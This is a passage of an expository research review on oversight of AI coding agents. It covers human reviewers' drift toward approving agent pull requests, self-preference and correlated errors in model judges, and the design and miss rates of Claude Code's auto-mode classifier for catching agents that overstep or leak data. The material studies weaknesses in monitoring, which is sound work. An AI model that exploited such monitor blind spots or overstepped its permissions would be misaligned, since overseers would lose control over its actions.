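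Researchers have linked later defects to review coverage, the share of changes that anyone reviews, and to participation, how much reviewers engage with those changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which participation predicted software quality, measured by defects that appeared after release. Rahman and colleagues report that coverage was also associated with quality. These are correlations, and teams that review well may also test well. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the size of a change and how widely it is spread across the code also affect how well reviewers find defects.

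Trust influenced approval long before agents wrote code. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's previous dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the odds of acceptance more than including tests did. Reviewers who go easier on a familiar agent are treating it much as reviewers have treated familiar contributors.

### Four hundred repeat reviewers

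The most direct evidence for lost vigilance comes from a June 2026 study by Yu and colleagues. It covers 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
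| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that did neither | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Even in the latest tenth, over half of the reviews neither approved the change nor formally asked for another version. The percentages count reviews, so someone who comments on a pull request three times before approving it adds three non-approvals and one approval. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

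Yu and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so reviewers weren't receiving smaller changes. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But this comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow individual reviewers.

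They also found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If the rise came from agents improving over those months, the date should have mattered more. But each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agent, in which case the submissions would improve with their experience even if the agent stayed the same.

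Yu and colleagues favour habituation mainly because comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply. But the data don't measure how deeply anyone inspected. People comment mostly when they find something to discuss, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. Approvals also often need no comment, whereas reviews that neither approve nor request changes usually consist of comments. Comments would therefore tend to fall as approvals rise, even if reviewers were just as careful.

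Reviewers also took longer to respond. The median time from the opening of a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes waited longer in a queue and then received less attention, which would fit a growing workload. GitHub doesn't record how long reviewers spent reading.

### Fewer comments, but no vaguer

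Reviewers who approve by reflex might also write emptier comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for this in 10,104 inline comments from the same group of reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they asked a question or proposed an action. None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest.

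Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers left fewer comments but made them just as specific. This would happen if reviewers read carefully and found fewer faults, or if they approved most changes with little scrutiny and read the rest properly.

The follow-up did detect a change when it used a language model to convert each comment into numbers representing its meaning. Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance, but not in a direction shared across reviewers. A reviewer who moved to another part of a project would show such a change too. Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest using this measure to monitor reviewers, but their best classifier scored 0.74 out of a perfect 1 at recognising a reviewer's later comments, barely above the 0.71 from labelling every comment "late".

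The June study reported a decline in the approval rate for human-written changes, while the follow-up reports no clear trend. Either way, the rate didn't rise alongside the one for agents' changes.

### More agent code gets a human review

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found the opposite trend in a July 2026 study that followed pull requests in 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The median agent-written change also took two to three hours to merge, up from about 20 minutes in May 2025.

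This doesn't directly contradict Yu and colleagues' findings. Their data end in July 2025, around when the share of unreviewed merges began to fall. They also examined reviewers' verdicts, while Agarwal and colleagues examined whether a person reviewed the change at all.

Reviewing more of an agent's changes can raise the approval rate without any loss of vigilance. Suppose a team reviews 50 of an agent's 100 changes, all difficult ones, and approves 15 at first reading. It then starts reviewing 38 easier changes too, and approves 23 of them. The approval rate rises from 30% to 43%, although the reviewers treat the difficult changes as they did before.

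The share of changes that get reviewed can also hold steady while people comment less on the code. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among merged changes with no detected AI use, someone other than the author still reviewed about 80%. But the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

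Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If comments per line fell by the same proportions for a typical contributor, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or up to 30% more, on nearly three times as much code. That looks more like overload than growing trust in agents, especially since comments per line also fell on changes with no detected AI use. But Bodkin and colleagues could identify only some of the AI-written code, and agents may write longer code that needs fewer comments per line.

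### Whether the person who asked for the code is a reviewer

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, a pull request can count as reviewed even if the only person who discussed it was the developer who asked the agent to write it. They calculated who took part in reviews for each project, then averaged the results across projects over the whole period, including the early months when many agent changes went unreviewed.

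| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the agent is treated as an author or a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and independent review covers 65.5% of agent-written changes, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, that developer is checking their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%, about half the rate for human-written ones.

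A developer who reviews an agent's code may spot a coding slip as easily as a colleague would, since neither of them wrote it. But if the developer misunderstood what the software should do and included that mistake in the agent's instructions, a colleague is more likely to notice it.

Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of how agents affect review because their data supported opposite conclusions. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label passages in a sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how practitioners think 26 factors influence one another. Most of the paths of influence involve how closely reviewers read and how skilled they are. A heavy workload and polished-looking code lead reviewers to read less closely, while suspicion of AI code has the opposite effect.

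The theory also includes feedback loops. Developers who skim learn less about their codebase and become worse at judging the next change, while those who read closely get better at it. The same agent could therefore weaken review in one team and strengthen it in another, and an average across teams would hide both effects. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims for others to test. It is based on what people say about review, and those who write about it publicly may not be typical.

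### Why the figures for unreviewed code differ

Estimates of how much agent code goes unreviewed range from about 12% to 84%, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Source | Changes counted | What was missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | All agent pull requests in their sample | Any recorded review, by a person or an agent | 61% |
| Duma and colleagues | The same pull requests | Any recorded review by a person | 84% |
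| Duma and colleagues | Only those in projects that also had human-written pull requests | Any recorded review by a person | 70% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agent changes merged in mid-2025 | Any human review | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agent changes merged in February 2026 | Any human review | About 12% |

Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read it and approved it silently. They therefore can't distinguish a careful silent approval from a careless one, or either from no review. They also include pull requests that nobody merged. In projects with both human and agent authors, 69% of human-written pull requests also had no recorded human review, almost the same share as for agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* at one point cites the 61% figure as the share without human review, but that share was 84%.

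People's actions in those reviews differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. An agent's pull request can therefore have a long record of human activity even if nobody evaluated the code. Some of the activity recorded under a person's name may also come from agents, which can act through people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI.

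Figures on who merges the code need similar care. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that the same account submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. They warn that letting an agent both write and merge code may limit independent oversight. But Codex produced about two thirds of the agent pull requests in their sample, and developers usually submit its work under their own names.

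*Merged, Not Measured* shows how much this matters for fixes meant to speed up software. Developers submitted work by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code from their own accounts. For 81% to 95% of these agents' merged fixes, depending on the agent, the developer who submitted the fix also merged it. Copilot, Devin and Jules submitted work from bot accounts, and someone else merged it in every case where GitHub recorded who merged it.

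Even so, some of these developers can hardly have checked the code. They merged 209 of the speed fixes within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. One fix, merged after four minutes, was meant to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but it never stored one of the values it needed, so the program often repeated the calculation anyway. Nothing shows that these developers were ever more careful, so this is better evidence of lenient review than of decay.

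### Wary in surveys, less so in an experiment

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

Some records of reviews fit these answers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of people's.

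But in an experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code changes labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, whichever label it had. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI code and still miss faults that are hard to see.

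### What happens after the merge

If reviewers' trust is justified, the agent code they approve should rarely need fixing after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5% needed a later fix for a problem they had introduced. Over a shared period, 3.7% of agents' changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

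By June 2025, according to Yu and colleagues, reviewers were approving agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's. Merged agent code from roughly the same period was also more likely than human code to be fixed later. This suggests that reviewers trusted agents' code more than its quality justified, rather than simply recognising good work. The evidence is mild because the fix rates include code that nobody reviewed, and because agents make fixes easier. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes, so developers may have corrected problems they would otherwise have left alone.

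The fix rates don't show how much review helped, either. Overall, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, the pattern reversed, and a change with ten times as much recorded review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also break more often, which would hide any benefit from the discussion.

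In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) looked for problems that may have gone unnoticed by running an automated code analyser on each project's code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were awkward structure that makes code harder to maintain. New bugs were less common but often severe. They conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

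*Merged, Not Measured* comes closest to testing approvals directly. Projects accepted 37% of speed fixes from an agent they hadn't seen before, and 70% from one whose work they had already merged at least 20 times. That resembles the rise among Yu and colleagues' reviewers, and it has the same two explanations. The researchers also ran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs its tests didn't cover.

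Maintainers still distinguished good work from bad to some extent. A language model compared 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project. It preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, without being told which one was merged. But the researchers didn't compare the quality of fixes that projects merged early in their experience with an agent with that of fixes they merged later, so the results can't show whether the growing trust was deserved.

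### The missing measurement

No study has measured the same reviewers' catch rate early and late in their experience with agents. Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest that the rate of defects after merging would be the cleanest test of habituation, but it could mislead. If reviewers never reject good work, that rate could stay flat or fall while they become less careful, provided the agent improves enough over the same period.

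| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad submissions | 200 | 100 |
| Bad submissions caught | 150 | 44 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 44% |
| Approval rate | 85% | 95.6% |
| Bad items among those approved | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The reviewers now miss more than half of the bad submissions, but a team that tracked only defects in merged code would see no change and might conclude that its growing trust was justified. If the agent later got worse, or the team switched to a weaker one, many more defects would get through.

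To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how much bad work reached the reviewers, including what they rejected. They could take a random sample of pull requests from early and late in each reviewer's history and have other engineers test them without knowing the dates or verdicts. If the share of bad submissions fell and reviewers still caught the same proportion of them, the extra approvals were justified. A lower catch rate on comparable defects would show a loss of vigilance, even if the agent had also improved. Researchers could measure the catch rate more directly by planting defects.

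## Whether a reviewer from another model family helps

Model reviewers are easier to test than people, because researchers can give several models the same work and compare the verdicts. They have used such comparisons to test the common advice that a model from one developer should review the work of a model from another. As the LeadDev survey showed, many teams instead have coding agents review their own code.

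A reviewer from another model family could be better for three reasons. A reviewer may favour its own output over equally good work (self-preference). It may also favour output from other models in its family, which share a developer and usually a name, such as Claude or Qwen (same-family preference). Even without either bias, it may miss the writer model's errors because it would have made them too (correlated errors).

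The choice of reviewer depends on the problem. If judges favour only their own output, a sibling model from the same developer would be impartial. If they also favour output from related models, the reviewer has to come from another family. If models from every developer make the same mistakes, changing the reviewer won't help much, and the pipeline needs other evidence, such as test results. Self-attribution bias is a separate problem because it depends on whether the conversation presents the work as the model's own.

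### Why a raw preference proves no bias

A model that prefers its own answers 80% of the time may have written the better answer that often. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such a preference rate can mislead. Models from four older open families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge was given its own output to judge, so any favouritism was towards another model in its family.

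A judge may favor its own family's answers because they are better, so comparing how it treats them with how it treats other families' answers doesn't isolate bias. By that comparison, the Qwen judge looked biased by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge by almost nothing, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Across the four families, this measure had a 0.95 correlation with answer quality. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won.

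| Family that wrote the answers | Wins with its own family's judge | Average wins with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same preference, which averages 6.7 points across all four families. Adding human verdicts on a sample of the pairs as a further check on quality barely changed the estimate. However, the two people who gave those verdicts agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so small differences in quality could remain.

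Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated self-preference from same-family preference with a regression on 5,364 answers that people had rated. In simplified form, it is:

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *k* (if a relative wrote it)

The terms *a* and *b* account for judges that are more generous than people or less sensitive to quality. Any remaining extra credit is self-preference (*s*) or same-family preference (*k*). Among the models tested, all of which are now old, GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted.

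Tests of self-preference need to control for whether the judge can solve the problem, as well as for answer quality. A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise any model's wrong answer to it, and the judge's own wrong answers come from the problems it can't solve. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies and replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the experiments, judges' uncertainty on problems they couldn't solve accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

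A gate can pass a wrong answer because the judge favours its own output or because it can't solve the problem. The first fault calls for an impartial judge, but the second calls for a more capable one, so switching to an equally weak model from another developer would not help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that harmful self-preference persists mainly where the judge does the task badly itself. It also found that longer reasoning reduced the problem, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of this with their stricter comparison.

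### How strongly recent judges favour their own work

In most studies, a judge chooses between answers, whereas a gate has to accept or reject one item. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested a setup closer to a gate in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, where twelve models checked outputs against fixed yes-or-no criteria. For code, each criterion was a test that the program either passed or failed, so the correct verdict did not depend on taste.

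Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge passed a criterion that the output had failed, which is one minus the catch rate. They then divided each judge's rate for its own output by its rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio below 1 means the judge was stricter with its own output. The table gives the ratios for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Code | Medical chat |
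|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's high ratio for code doesn't measure what share of failures GPT-5 caught. Missing 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would give the same ratio as missing 0.1% and 2%. GPT-5 was right on 97% of code criteria. Its own failures were also probably subtler than those of weaker models, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Results were similar when judges assessed other models from their own family. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate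 it.

Newer models still rank their own answers higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

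The study included two models from each developer, and judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate same-family preference. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, the average would have been about half as large, roughly 0.6 places. This suggests that judges favoured the answers of the other model in their family almost as much as their own. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether judges from the same family or from other families were more accurate.

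A model that ranks its own work highly won't necessarily approve more of it. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of competing answers, yet on a scale from 0 to 5 it scored them 0.75 points lower than outside judges did. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than outside judges did. If a gate approved everything above a fixed score, Terra would be stricter with its own work than the average outside judge, and Gemini would be more lenient. Terra may be stricter because it gives low scores in general.

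### Judges that are impartial or stricter with themselves

Some models favour their own answers when judging, while others are harder on them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine were harder on themselves, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, at 31 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardest on itself, choosing its own answer both times in 19% of pairs, 23 points below its baseline.

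These results depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal. If those models overrated Claude's style, they would have paired its answers with better ones, and an impartial judge would have chosen the other answer. In a check on deliberately close cases, people agreed with the models 80% of the time about whether a pair was equal.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges favour reviewers from their own model family and found no such preference. They planted 357 errors in scientific papers, had AI systems review the papers, and asked judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether each review had caught each error. The judge from the reviewer's own family credited it with fewer catches than the other two judges did, by 1.4 percentage points on astrophysics papers and by 0.2 points on machine-learning papers, where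 the difference could easily be chance.

The judges in that audit had a description of each planted error, so they only had to check whether the review mentioned it. This left little room for subjective judgment, and the three judges agreed closely. Same-family preference probably matters more when a reviewer has to decide for itself whether the work is good, as most reviewer agents do.

### Familiar text, recognition and shared training

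Judges may favour text they find easy to predict. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice as high a probability to the words in answers from their own model family as to those in other families' answers. Controlling for this reduced their estimate of same-family preference by 61%. Predictability may not explain even that part of the preference, since models with similar training could find the same answers both predictable and convincing.

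Recognition is another possible explanation for the preference. Ansari and colleagues normally hid the names of the models, so the preference they measured doesn't depend on a label. When they showed the names on 200 questions, the effect fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the author's name is therefore unlikely to make a reviewer impartial.

A judge could still recognise its own style. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to how well judges could identify their own output. It was also much stronger when a judge compared its own answer with another model's than when it checked one output at a time. Studies that use comparisons may therefore overstate self-preference at a gate that reviews one output at a time.

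Shared training data is harder to test because researchers often can't see it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suspected that training data might explain why self-preference was weaker on summaries than on open questions, but they couldn't check without access to the data. Pombal and colleagues note that many models from different developers have probably learned from similar data or from each other's output, so using a reviewer from another developer doesn't guarantee independence.

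### When different models make the same mistakes

Even an impartial reviewer is of little use if it shares the writer's misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

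Some wrong options can attract any model, so researchers compare how often two models choose the same wrong option with how often they would do so by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made this comparison on difficult science questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option 67% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model, against 31% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison used only 14 or 15 questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline that estimates each pair's expected overlap from how often other models' wrong answers match.

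*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models were older, and unforeseeable events would push all their errors in the same direction.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) offers the most useful comparison for choosing a reviewer. It measured the errors in rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

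If the errors of *n* answers have correlation *r*, then by a standard formula, averaging them is as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With these correlations, two answers from the same model count as 1.05 independent answers, two from different models count as 1.26, and even 30 from different models would count as only 1.65. On this evidence, a different model adds some independence, but one from a different developer may add no more than another model from the same developer. The models were small, though, and the correlations are for producing answers, which is different from reviewing them.

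Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 open models judge answers to nine sets of problems. They measured the gain in accuracy from counting only the answers the reviewer accepted. If 70% of all answers are correct and 85% of accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from another model family and smallest when models reviewed their own answers. The gain shrank as the writer's and reviewer's own solutions became more alike.

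Lu and colleagues also found that more capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. This is the best evidence for using an outside reviewer. But part of the advantage may come from ability, because models from other families are, on average, weaker than a strong reviewer and may make more obvious mistakes. Self-review may also add little because some models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their solutions, compared with only 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

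### Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewing each other's code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice on two widely used coding models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. This gave four pairings of writer and reviewer, plus two sets of unreviewed drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected one. The study used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

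| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

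Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts produced 21 more working programs, and GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts produced 15 more. Most of the gain therefore came from having a second look. Claude's greater skill, its different model family or chance could explain the other six. At least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program.

Using a reviewer from another model family isn't enough to improve drafts. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three and broke 13. In one case it replaced a working way of calculating a moving median with a new one that failed. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's working drafts and 7% of its own, perhaps because it was more inclined to rewrite unfamiliar code. But Claude's working drafts also included at least 23 solutions to problems that GPT-5.5 had failed by itself, which it would be more likely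 to get wrong if it rewrote them.

The drop from 91.4% to 82.8% was narrowly statistically significant, but the difference between the two cross-model pairings, 89.7% and 82.8%, was not significant. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from Claude's higher starting point. They tested one pair of models, and no reviewed combination beat Claude working alone.

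The experiment also doesn't measure approve-or-reject verdicts. To fix a draft, a reviewer had to notice the error and write a correct program, whereas a reviewer at a gate only has to notice it. Claude's catch rate on GPT-5.5's drafts could therefore be higher than the 26 of 33 it fixed. The number of broken drafts doesn't give the false rejection rate either. A reviewer that needlessly rewrote a working program without breaking it did no damage here, but at a gate it would have rejected good work. If the reviewers had been able to run tests, they might have fixed more drafts and broken fewer.

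### Skill matters more than family

AI reviewers can differ greatly in skill. In their audit of AI peer reviewers, Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to review each paper. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Same-family preference is unlikely to explain these differences, because the three models ranked in the same order on the astrophysics papers, where a Claude model had planted the errors, and on the machine-learning papers, where a Gemini model had.

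At those catch rates, GPT-5.5 would stop about 18 of 30 bad items and Gemini about four. A same-family preference of seven percentage points would let about two more bad items through, if it lowered the catch rate by as much as it shifted choices in Awuni and colleagues' comparisons. This estimate is rough, and GPT-5's results on its own code suggest that some reviewers are much worse on their own work. Prompts can also matter more than model family. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's catch rate on the astrophysics papers to 37.3% and Claude's to 53.3%.

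The best reviewer depends on the task. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors in papers than Claude did, but Claude was better at reviewing code. In Tanveer's mathematics experiment, which did use approve-or-reject verdicts, the gap between reviewers of the same solutions was similarly wide.

A team should choose a reviewer first for how well it catches errors in the kind of work the team's agents produce, without rejecting too much good work. If two candidates do about equally well, the one from a different family than the writing model is the safer choice, because it is less likely to favour that model's style and may catch more of the errors that model misses. The team should test both on drafts from the writing model, since a reviewer that does well on other models' code can still overlook mistakes by a model from its own family.

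## Whether an automated check can replace a tired approver

Some vendors and researchers want models to take over the routine approvals that people have stopped reading, leaving people only the riskiest decisions. A model could improve on inattentive approvers without being an excellent reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. But once a model replaces the approver, nobody else reviews the dangerous commands it misses.

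### The case for ending routine human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over code inspection for most changes. Teams review code to find defects, enforce a common style, share knowledge and keep track of what colleagues are changing, and developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it. Monperrus argues that agents can do all of this more cheaply because they can read whole files and their history, run the tests, fix what they find and explain a change on request.

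Monperrus also rejects the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. Agents produce plausible code whose errors are hard to see in the changed lines, so reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests. Reviewers also can't keep up as agents write more. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code and call in a person when it is uncertain or the risk is high. People would still decide on new architecture, high-risk changes, and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

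Monperrus's complaint about human review fits the evidence on overloaded reviewers, but the case for replacing those reviewers with agents is weaker. Monperrus reports no new data, and much of the cited evidence shows agents fixing software issues, which is a different skill from rejecting a bad fix. Monperrus also asserts that people catch fewer and fewer of the defects that agents miss, but doesn't measure how people and agents perform on the same changes. To address shared blind spots, the paper proposes requiring several agents to agree and using specialised models for security. This would help less than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes.

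### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to permission prompts. Anthropic describes the process as follows.

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as one allowing a particular test command, also still apply. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
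2. The agent can edit most files inside the project without a check, because the developer can inspect and undo those edits later.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. It begins with a fast yes-or-no answer, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
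5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and must look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps hostile text in a file or web page from reaching the classifier directly. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, a false note led judges to abandon correct verdicts, which suggests that this filtering is worthwhile.

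In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, the classifier did worse on cases of agents overstepping when it was given the explanations and results. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback, because the classifier can't check whether an agent trying to cancel a job looked up the job's number or invented it.

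### Fewer interruptions, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full process.

| | Fast filter alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Catch rate, 52 real cases of overstepping | 93.4% | 83% |
| Catch rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 98.2% | 94.3% |

The slower check can only release actions that the fast filter stopped, so it can't raise the catch rate. On these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions and 11% of the dangerous ones that the filter had flagged.

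If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the slower check would prevent about 81,000 needless blocks per million actions but let through 104 more dangerous actions. That is one extra miss for every 780 needless blocks avoided. After a needless block, the agent usually has to try only once more, so the slower check is a good choice when mistakes are easy to undo, but it is much harder to defend when a mistake could delete a production database.

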